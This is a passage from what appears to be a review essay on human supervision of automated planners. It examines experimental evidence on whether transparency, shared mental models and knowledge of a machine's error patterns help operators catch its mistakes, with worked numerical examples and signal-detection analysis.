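The experiment assumed perfect sensors and included no deliberately wrong plans, but some participants still thought the planner was making mistakes, and one complained of having to "trick it into doing things". Clare and colleagues treated such complaints mainly as a problem of trust, because the algorithm had optimised its plans. But the bidding method guaranteed only that the vehicles' assignments would not conflict, so participants who thought they saw a better plan may have been right. Nobody scored the individual plans, so we don't know how many bad ones the operators caught or accepted.

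### Better than which team?

Studies of shared models use different baselines from the 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analyses found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Among the studies that found gains from shared models, Gervits and colleagues compared teams with well-informed robots to teams with badly informed ones, Nikolaidis and Shah compared two ways of training a robot, and Clare and colleagues compared three versions of a planner. None of these three studies measured how the person or the machine would have done alone.

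That comparison would make little sense for the tube repairs, because neither the astronaut nor the robots could do them without the other, so a team of both was bound to do better. In the 2018 experiment, however, the robots could have found every tool and shut off every panel without an operator. They were slow on their own only because participants were required to supervise them, so they paused after each action to wait for a command. Robots that shared information and did not pause might have beaten every human-robot team in the study.

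A team can gain from a shared model and still do worse than the machine alone. In the hypothetical missions described earlier, the operator accepted 80% of the wrong proposals and rejected about 7% of the right ones. Suppose a shared store of information raises the planner's correct proposals from 90 to 95 out of 100, while the operator's acceptance and rejection rates stay the same.

| | Before sharing | After sharing |
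|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 90 right | 95 right |
| Team | 86 right | about 90 right |
| Team's shortfall against the planner | 4 | about 5 |
| Wrong proposals that the operator accepts | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

Comparing only the two teams would show a clear benefit from sharing, while comparing the second team with its planner alone would show that the person made things worse. Both findings would be correct, but the operator would be no better at catching errors than before.

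## Does seeing a planner's reasoning help operators catch its errors?

When robots share data only with each other, the operator's mental model may not change. The usual way to improve that model is *transparency*, which means showing the operator the machine's goals, reasoning, predictions or uncertainty. Designers can add transparency without changing how the machine plans, and operators get the information when they are making a decision, which a training course cannot offer. Unlike model reconciliation, transparency doesn't require the machine to estimate what the operator believes.

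### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided transparency into three levels, one for each part of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). The examples in the table come from the four-aircraft mission.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing: its state, goals and plans | Aircraft 2 is taking the direct route to target 3 |
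| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The direct route is shortest, and no missile battery covers it |
| 3 | What it expects, and with what uncertainty | Arrival in 8 minutes, with a 95% chance of getting through |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the planner's data omit a new missile battery covering this route. An operator who has read the commander's message about the battery can see that the reason at level 2 is false, but one who missed the message will find nothing wrong at any level. The 95% at level 3 comes from the same incomplete data, so it only makes the route look safer.

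Showing operators more information doesn't guarantee that they learn from it. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status, another also saw the terrain features that affected its choices, and a third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The researchers expected situation awareness to rise with each addition, but the groups' answers to questions about the vehicle did not differly significantly. With so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The students also did not have to accept or reject a plan.

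### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether seeing an agent's reasons helps people reject its wrong proposals. In two experiments from the mid-2010s, participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed. A software agent called RoboLeader proposed detours around possible hazards, and participants accepted or rejected each detour.

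The first experiment had 60 participants aged 18 to 32. Each completed three missions of about half an hour. Each mission included six proposals, two of them wrong. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and messages from command reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If fog had cleared, for example, the detour was unnecessary. Participants had to acknowledge a proposal within 15 seconds, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so nobody had to approve a detour for lack of time.

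The operators also watched camera feeds for armed people, answered questions from command, and ignored messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. But they always received enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader, so accepting a wrong proposal was over-reliance in the strict sense.

Wright and colleagues assigned 20 people to each of three conditions. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. All three conditions concern level 2, because none gave predictions or uncertainty.

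| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 0.75 (6%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

Showing people a short reason for a proposal reduced how often they accepted wrong proposals by almost two-thirds (p = 0.001), without significantly increasing how often they rejected right ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that transparency can help people catch a machine's errors. Showing the age of the report as well removed most of the benefit (p = 0.016).

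The report's abstract also states that the extra information reduced performance. Wrong acceptances did increase, but the fall in correct decisions from 15.7 to 14.7 was not statistically significant.

It is surprising that one extra number did so much harm, because participants could have used it to compare an old report with a newer message from command. Wright and colleagues suggest that the number made the situation seem ambiguous, so participants deferred to the agent. They did not test this explanation, for example by telling some participants how to interpret the number.

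Participants' opinions of RoboLeader were a poor guide to how well they used it. The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. The difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the group that also saw the report's age. A designer who chose the display that users said they preferred could have picked one that led to more errors.

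### When operators have more information of their own

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's explanations were also much longer, covering every marked hazard on both routes and the weight RoboLeader gave each.

| Average per person | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
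| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 (17%) | 0.90 (15%) | 1.50 (25%) |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 (31%) | 3.80 (32%) | 3.10 (26%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

This time, the explanations did not significantly change how many wrong proposals participants accepted. Without explanations, participants accepted only 17% of the wrong proposals, so there were fewer errors for explanations to prevent.

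The effect of the extra map information is clearest in the groups that weren't given reasons, because RoboLeader's messages to them were equally uninformative in both experiments. The average number of wrong proposals accepted fell from 3.25 to 1.00, but the number of right proposals rejected rose from 0.85 to 3.75. Participants thus made 2.25 fewer errors of the first kind but 2.9 more of the second, so the extra information helped overall only if accepting a wrong proposal is at least 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Driving into an ambush may well be that much worse than an unnecessary delay.

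*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation behind these experiments, concludes that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from a badly judged level of transparency. The results support this for wrong acceptances, but operators who had this information also rejected more proposals at every level of transparency, including many good ones. Among people who saw reasons without the age of the report, correct decisions fell from 15.7 in the first experiment to 13.3 in the second. Their messages were longer in the second experiment, so the map may not have caused the whole fall.

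### Overload or complacency?

The third group in the first experiment may have approved more wrong proposals because the extra information overloaded them or because they had stopped evaluating the proposals carefully. Wright and colleagues suggest both explanations at different points. They used an eye tracker to look for signs of mental effort, such as wider pupils.

In the first experiment, the eye tracker gave complete data for 12 people in each group. Pupil size and the number and length of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) didn't differ significantly between groups. Overall workload ratings didn't differ either, but the third group tended to report less time pressure and frustration than the second. The third group also answered more questions correctly about objects and people around the convoy. Wright and colleagues think these participants probably neglected the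 route decisions to watch their surroundings.

This counts against overload, but only weakly. With 12 people in each group, the eye tracker could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the second experiment, people who saw no reasons had larger pupils than people who did (p = 0.045), which suggests that the reasons made the task easier. Adding the age of the report did not enlarge the pupils. However, a test across all three groups was not significant, and pupil size also changes with lighting and distance from the screen. The group that saw both the reasons and the report's age spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds than the group that saw only the reasons, averaging 40 compared with 48 (p = 0.052). Wright and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the group with more information was overwhelmed, but the pupil data conflict with that interpretation.

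Evidence for complacency would have to show that people approved a detour without first looking at the relevant message. The eye-tracking measures cannot show this, because the researchers averaged them over whole missions.

### Better accuracy without catching more errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested much fuller explanations on 131 students who had no other task. In each of 200 missions, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Each mission gave these three different weights, and conditions such as rain could change them. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

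Every student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The simpler one showed how much weight the Recommender gave each quality. The fuller one, which covered all three levels of transparency, also showed graphs of the Recommender's calculations, and every error was visible in them. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. If it had used the wrong number for the rain's effect, the graph showed that number.

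| Average | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Students also reported a lower workload and greater trust with the fuller display, but they caught almost no more of the Recommender's errors. For every 100 missions, the fuller display added about four correct decisions, nearly all on missions where the Recommender was right.

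In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, which serve as a rough manual baseline, the students chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. When the Recommender later gave wrong advice, they chose correctly 72% or 73% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the later missions may have been harder and the students had gained experience by then, but it suggests that wrong advice misled some students who would otherwise have chosen correctly, and that the fuller display did little to prevent this.

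### How people can agree more and judge better

Tatasciore and colleagues report that the fuller display improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong, but also made them more inclined to agree. These findings seem to conflict, but they come from two separate measures. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a person accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong advice that they accept (the over-reliance rate). Then

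$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the person distinguishes right advice from wrong more accurately. A lower $c$ means that they are more inclined to accept advice of either kind.

With the simpler display, $H$ is 0.86 and $F$ is 0.28, which gives a $d'$ of 1.66 and a $c$ of −0.25. With the fuller display, $H$ rises to 0.91 and $F$ barely changes, at 0.27, so $d'$ rises to 1.95 and $c$ falls to −0.36. The published figures differ slightly because they are averages of the individual students' scores. The students agreed more often because they accepted more good advice, so a fall in $c$ alone does not show that automation bias has increased.

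However, the students were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they could have used this ability to catch more errors. If $c$ had stayed at −0.25 while $d'$ rose to 1.95, they would have accepted about 23% of the wrong advice instead of 27%.

Whether that would have been better depends on how bad each mistake is. If both mistakes are equally bad and advice is right 75% of the time, correct decisions are most frequent when $c$ is $\ln(1/3)/d'$, or about −0.56. By that standard, the students should have been more inclined to agree. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting right advice, the best value of $c$ is zero, and they should have been less inclined to agree.

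The same formulas help explain the RoboLeader results. In the first experiment, giving a reason raised $d'$ from about 1.4 to 2.2. In the second, extra map information without reasons left $d'$ nearly unchanged, at about 1.5, but moved $c$ from −0.8 to 0.2, so participants became more sceptical of every proposal without getting much better at recognising the wrong ones. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages. The second experiment was also probably harder, since participants had to weigh hazards on two routes.

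### Confidence ratings

About half of the students in the Recommender experiment also saw a confidence rating for each piece of advice. They learned beforehand that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The ratings were accurate, but these students performed no better overall than those who did not see them.

The students did use the Recommender's confidence ratings. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right advice but rejected only 64% of wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of right advice and rejected 74% of wrong advice. The Recommender's higher confidence made them agree more without significantly improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. The fuller display was no more helpful when the rating was low, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low rating would prompt students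 to study the graphs more closely.

In an earlier experiment with pilots, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that confidence ratings did reduce automation bias. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid in that experiment was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well just by rejecting its advice. A student who rejected the advice of an aid that was right 60% of the time would be wrong more often than right.

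### Other vehicles, ships and control rooms

Other experiments with unmanned vehicles have produced conflicting results on error detection. Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) had people choose between plans for several vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in both studies used the machine's advice more accurately when the machine was more transparent, without taking longer or having a higher workload. But Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

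The machine's reliability may explain some of the disagreement. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two levels of transparency with a more reliable and a less reliable aid. Greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that people using the more reliable aid may not have examined the explanation closely enough. This fits the checking rule, under which a check is worth less when the planner is more reliable. The result is also discouraging, because designers will try to make planners as reliable as they can.

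Professionals may use explanations better than students do. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) studied transparency with 34 ship's navigators. Tatasciore and colleagues list this experiment with studies of experts in nuclear control rooms and automated driving, which have generally supported transparency. They also cite it when urging caution about adding explanations where decisions are urgent. Reading the system's reasons for a turn leaves a navigator less time to decide whether the turn is safe.

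Experts can perform better in such studies without catching more wrong proposals. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that experts often monitor a system and intervene when necessary, rather than accept or reject one proposal after another. Transparency can then help them understand the situation or act sooner even if the machine makes no mistake.

### What makes an explanation useful for catching errors?

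Much of the difference between RoboLeader and the Recommender probably comes from the effort needed to check their explanations. In the first RoboLeader experiment, RoboLeader's reason was a single hazard, which the participant could compare with one message from command. The Recommender's graphs showed up to three calculations, and the student had to compare each one with the map. In about 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the calculations contained an error too small to change the result, so a student who found an error still had to redo part of the planning to work out whether it mattered.

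Some people can also make such checks more easily than others. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who were good at rotating objects mentally made better decisions than others when they saw only a reason, but not in the other two conditions. In the second experiment, people with a larger working memory accepted fewer wrong proposals. Wright and colleagues tested many such relationships, so some of these results may be due to chance.

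An operator also needs independent information to check the planner's reasoning against. Participants in both RoboLeader experiments and the Recommender experiment always had it, so none of these shows how people use explanations without it. An explanation could make a bad plan more convincing to an operator without such information, as the example of the missile battery suggests.

The role of workload is less certain, and workload alone doesn't explain why the RoboLeader and Recommender results differ. RoboLeader's reasons helped people who were busy with other tasks, perhaps by showing them which message mattered. The students using the Recommender had nothing else to do and already rejected 72% of its wrong advice with the simpler display. Reasons might therefore help most when people are too busy to check unaided, but when Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft added other tasks to a similar experiment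 in 2023, transparency still mainly increased how often people accepted right advice. A direct test would give everyone the same proposals and separately vary how busy they are and how many steps it takes to check an explanation.

None of these experiments used explanations written by a language model. The Recommender's graphs showed the quantities behind its advice, so any factor it left out was visibly missing. A language-model agent, however, can give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. An operator could then confirm that the reason is true and still miss the flaw in the plan.

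## Does knowing a machine's limits help operators catch its errors?

An operator who knows when a planner tends to go wrong can catch its mistakes without following its reasoning on each plan. For example, an operator who knows that the planner does not use chat messages can check every target mentioned in the chat and spend less time on the rest.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a machine's *error boundary* as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a route planner fails only on routes over water at night. An operator who distrusts all routes over water wastes time checking the daytime ones. If the operator distrusts only routes over a particular bay, they miss the errors on night routes over other water.

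### Learning where a machine fails

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people could learn an error boundary from experience. Online workers played a game in which a machine called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by working out when Marvin failed.

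On average, workers gradually learned when the machine, called Marvin, was wrong. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject its answers about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so, before she worked out that colour made no difference.

Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. They did better if Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than if it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They tended to do worse when they could see more features of each object, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

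The errors also had to be consistent. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, more and more workers made the best choice as the game went on, even if Marvin sometimes got those objects right. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this difference, because workers had less to gain from learning the rule in the second version. Accepting an answer about an object outside the rule earned 4 cents in the first version but an average of 1 cent in the second (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

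Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, which would make learning look easier than it was. The game also paid or charged workers immediately, whereas a supervisor may never find out that a route was wasteful. Workers learned the machine's limits partly by accepting wrong answers, which would be unacceptable if a wrong answer meant a strike on a cancelled target.

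Researchers still know little about which kinds of error people can learn to expect. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When an update moves the errors

Improving a planner can make an operator's knowledge of it obsolete. Suppose a planner proposes 100 routes, 80 over land and 20 over sea. It gets all the land routes right but only half of the sea routes. The operator has learned this, so they approve land routes unchecked and check every sea route, catching and correcting 80% of the errors.

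The developers then replace the planner with one that gets 95 routes right instead of 90. The table compares two possible replacements, assuming the operator carries on as before and never rejects a correct route.

| | Old planner | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong land routes (unchecked) | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrong sea routes (checked) | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Planner alone | 90 right | 95 right | 95 right |
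| Errors the operator catches | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Team | 98 right | 95 right | 99 right |

Update A makes the planner more accurate, but the team becomes less accurate than it was with the old planner because the errors have moved to routes that the operator had good reason to trust. The operator now spends time checking sea routes that are all correct. Update B is no more accurate than update A, but its errors are on routes the operator already checks.

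In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that people can do worse after an update makes their AI more accurate. Workers in an assembly-line game judged 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. The update only removed errors for one group, but for another it also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. The second group earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

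The payoffs made this result easy to produce. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, that is a gain of 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong answer. Performance stabilised again as workers adapted, so if errors were less expensive, a better machine could eventually earn workers more than they lost while relearning.

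Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

Here $h_1$ is the old system and $h_2$ the new one. If update B's new errors all fall on sea routes that the old planner got right, both updates score 85/90, or about 94%, even though one harms this team and the other helps it. Under Bansal and colleagues' stricter definition, a *locally compatible* update must be right wherever the old system was right and the user trusted it. Only update B meets this requirement.

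Ordinary machine learning can produce much less compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later programs were more accurate, but they failed on 24% to 60% of the cases that the earlier ones had got right, depending on the task and the type of program. Because the training data grew 25-fold, these figures may overstate the problem for routine updates.

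Developers can reduce it by changing what the new system is trained to minimise. If $L$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, Bansal and colleagues use

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}(h_1(x) = y) \cdot L$$

where $\mathbb{1}(h_1(x) = y)$ is 1 if the old system got the case right and 0 otherwise. A new error therefore costs more than an old one, and $\lambda_c$ determines how much more. In their simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost a good deal. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, with gains that varied widely between them.

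Developers can also tell users what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", which state how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For update A, one sentence about land routes would be enough if the developers had found the new errors and the operator acted on the warning.

### Being told and finding out

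*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey from the late 2000s, compared two ways of teaching operators that a machine can fail. Twenty-four people operated a simulated process-control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

People who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors. They seem to have learned to watch for the kind of failure they had experienced rather than to distrust the aid in general.

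Skitka's briefing on the two kinds of error had the opposite effect, reducing only commission errors. Experiencing one failure of the aid may remind people to check for problems when it gives no alert, which a warning alone did not do. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks and training.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that exposing trainees to rare failures of a diagnostic aid reduced their complacency, but warned that it might not prevent all commission errors. Around 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures influenced people more than a period of reliable service did. A few planned failures in training might therefore offset some of the trust that builds up during normal work, but operators could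 become less attentive again as successes accumulate.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training made some errors less common, but the improvement depended on the kind of error.

### Reading about a teammate or practising with it

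Operators also need to know how a machine normally behaves. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues tested three ways of preparing 60 people to work with a software agent. Each participant flew one simulated aircraft while the agent flew another, and together they had to identify targets and the weapons around them. Twenty participants read a six-page description of how the agent made decisions and what it did well or badly. Another 20 flew one practice round with it. The remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands.

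| Average | Description | Practice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Correct predictions of the agent's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither kind of preparation led to significantly higher scores or better predictions. But the quiz had only three questions and each group had only 20 people, so the quiz could easily have missed a real difference in understanding.

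Preparation did affect how people divided the work. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. People who had read the description or practised did this more than those who had done neither, especially in the first two of the four rounds. The unprepared group began to do the same later.

People learned somewhat different things from reading and from practice. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. They also tended to leave all the dangerous work to the agent, which protected their own aircraft but kept many of them from earning the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities. Almost 90% of them correctly predicted that it would investigate targets on its way to another area, compared with 80% of readers. But fewer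 than half of them knew whether it would choose a single nearby target or a distant cluster, compared with 60% of readers.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with guided practice and free experimentation. They did not test this combination, but it seems sensible for learning to coordinate with an agent. Their experiment provides no evidence on whether it helps operators catch the agent's errors, because participants did not have to accept or reject wrong advice. Watching an agent work normally can teach an operator to predict what it will do next without showing where it fails.

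### Seeing the danger without acting

Knowing that a machine has limits doesn't guarantee that a person will act when it reaches one. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driver had to intervene to avoid hitting it.

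Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their own responsibilities. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) also reports that 21 drivers crashed and 55 did not.

The researchers attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. They think that looking at the obstacle is not enough and that a driver must also understand the need to act. The drivers had heard that the system had limits, but after half an hour of smooth driving they may have expected it to cope. Their failures to intervene were commission errors.

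Some people might also have hit a suddenly revealed obstacle while steering by hand, so the 28% does not measure how many crashes the automation caused. But the experiments do show that people can crash even when they have received instructions and are paying steady attention. An operator who sees an aircraft heading towards a known missile battery might likewise wait for the planner to turn it round.

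### Knowing about AI in general

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examines how automation bias relates to general knowledge of AI, rather than to knowledge of a particular machine's limits. In a survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to using it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

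People who know a little about AI may have learned what it can do before learning how it fails. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background rather than assigning it, so another difference between the groups could explain the pattern. Teaching people about AI would not necessarily produce the same pattern.

Bowers and colleagues found a hint that general knowledge of AI can make it harder to predict a particular agent's behaviour. Among participants who had read about the agent or practised with it, those with experience of AI or machine learning made an average of 1.45 correct predictions out of 3, compared with 2.11 for the others. Among participants who had done neither, those with experience did better (1.69 compared with 1.14). The researchers suggest that experienced people applied assumptions that did not always fit this agent. The subgroups were small, and the researchers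 describe the overall trend as weak.

### Agreement with a computer that was always right

Knowing that a planner fails in storms helps an operator catch its errors only if the operator can see that there is a storm. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) claimed in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* that showing people the conditions behind a decision reduces over-reliance. They expected this to give the person and the computer a shared awareness of the situation, and with it a better shared mental model.

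Ninety online participants, in six groups, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe. A computer proposed a landing path, and participants studied six charts of it before choosing to land or abort. They then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision. Each person did this ten times, with no time limit.

Four of the groups first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. Two of these also had to answer questions about that information. Two more groups saw only the charts. One group in each pair also had to rate every chart as good, bad or "maybe", but this made no significant difference to the results in the table.

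| | Without the conditions | With the conditions | Effect of showing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the advice | 60–85% | 80–95% | p = 0.0001 |
| Agreement after the advice | about 90% | about 90% | p = 0.93 |
| Switching to the computer's view | more | less | p < 0.0001 |

The computer in Srivastava and colleagues' study was right every time, so everyone who switched to its answer moved from a wrong answer to a right one. They interpreted the greater switching among people who had not seen the conditions as over-reliance, but it was correct reliance, because there were no wrong recommendations to accept.

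The difference in switching also follows largely from the other two results. Someone who agrees with the computer on 7 of 10 landings at first and 9 at the end must have switched at least twice, while someone who agrees on 9 both times may not have switched at all. People who had seen the conditions started with more right answers, so they had fewer to correct. Those who had not seen them might have followed wrong advice just as readily, but the experiment could not show this.

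The result supports the narrower claim that information about the conditions improves people's own judgement before they receive any advice. Srivastava and colleagues wrote in their discussion that team performance had improved, but acknowledged in their conclusion that final performance had not improved significantly. They also recognised that, because the computer was always right, they could not distinguish agreeing with it from performing well, and they planned to test a less reliable one.

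### A computer that was sometimes wrong

The same researchers published that test in 2023, in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. The paper presents the 2022 results again as its first phase, then adds a second phase with 90 participants and a computer that was right 60% of the time. The computer failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal to participants.

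This corrects the main flaw, because people could now accept a wrong recommendation. Those who had seen the conditions accepted one less often (p = 0.0006). Their final agreement with the computer's wrong recommendations fell towards 40% as they received more information and had to engage with it. Their agreement with its right recommendations rose towards 100%, so they do not appear to have become more sceptical of its recommendations in general.

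How often people agreed with the computer before seeing its advice was less informative. Srivastava and colleagues treated 60% agreement as ideal, since a person who judged every landing correctly would agree with this computer 60% of the time. But a person can reach 60% while making many mistakes. Suppose the computer judges six out of ten landings correctly. One person agrees with it on only those six and gets all ten right. Another agrees on four of those six and on two of the four it gets wrong. The second person also agrees 60% of the time but gets only six landings right.

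Agreement between the machine's answer and the person's answer before seeing the advice is useful only when researchers count it separately for the machine's right and wrong answers. It measures how often the person is also right when the machine is right, and how often the person independently makes the same mistake, and so has no reason to object, when the machine is wrong. The overall figure combines the two, and it did not differ significantly between groups in the second phase (p = 0.21).

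The comparison of wrong recommendations also has a weakness, because some groups never saw the weather conditions that predicted the computer's failures. Srivastava and colleagues designed the errors so that novices could detect them, but did not establish that novices could do so from the charts alone. If they couldn't, participants in these groups lacked the evidence to reject a wrong recommendation, and accepting it was not strictly over-reliance.

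Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the information improved people's mental model of the computer, helping them recognise when it fails. Perhaps it did, but participants may just have seen a dust storm and judged that landing was dangerous, without learning anything about the computer. The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly verify that shared awareness improved. They inferred it partly from better performance, reasoning that high-performing teams have shared mental models, which is circular.

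A clearer test would show all participants the weather but tell only half of them that the computer fails in dust storms. If that half rejected more of the computer's wrong recommendations, knowing its limits would be the likely reason. Asking all participants afterwards when the computer fails would show whether the others had worked it out for themselves.

Even when shown the weather, people ended up agreeing with roughly four in ten of the wrong recommendations. Some of these may have been their own mistakes rather than the result of the advice. Srivastava and colleagues recorded each decision before and after the recommendation but reported only the final agreement. They could have separated these two causes by counting how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

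## Can sharing a model weaken supervision?

A supervisor makes a system safer by catching the machine's mistakes. The most serious objection to shared mental models is that they can remove this protection, because an operator who adopts the planner's view of the world may also adopt its mistakes and so fail to notice them. Even a careful, sceptical operator who learned about the threat areas from the planner's map can miss a missile battery that the map leaves out.

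Suppose that the planner and the operator each judge whether a series of routes is safe. The planner is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator, judging alone, is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the routes. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p_M\,p_H + \rho\,\sqrt{p_M(1-p_M)}\,\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)}$$

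where $p_M$ and $p_H$ are the error rates of the machine and the human. The two square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 8%. Shared errors become four times as common, although neither party has become less accurate.

The table shows other correlations, assuming that the operator objects whenever their own judgement differs from the planner's.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Planner's errors that the operator catches | Only the operator wrong |
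|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

In every row, the operator judges 80% of the routes correctly, but the share of the planner's errors they catch ranges from all to none.

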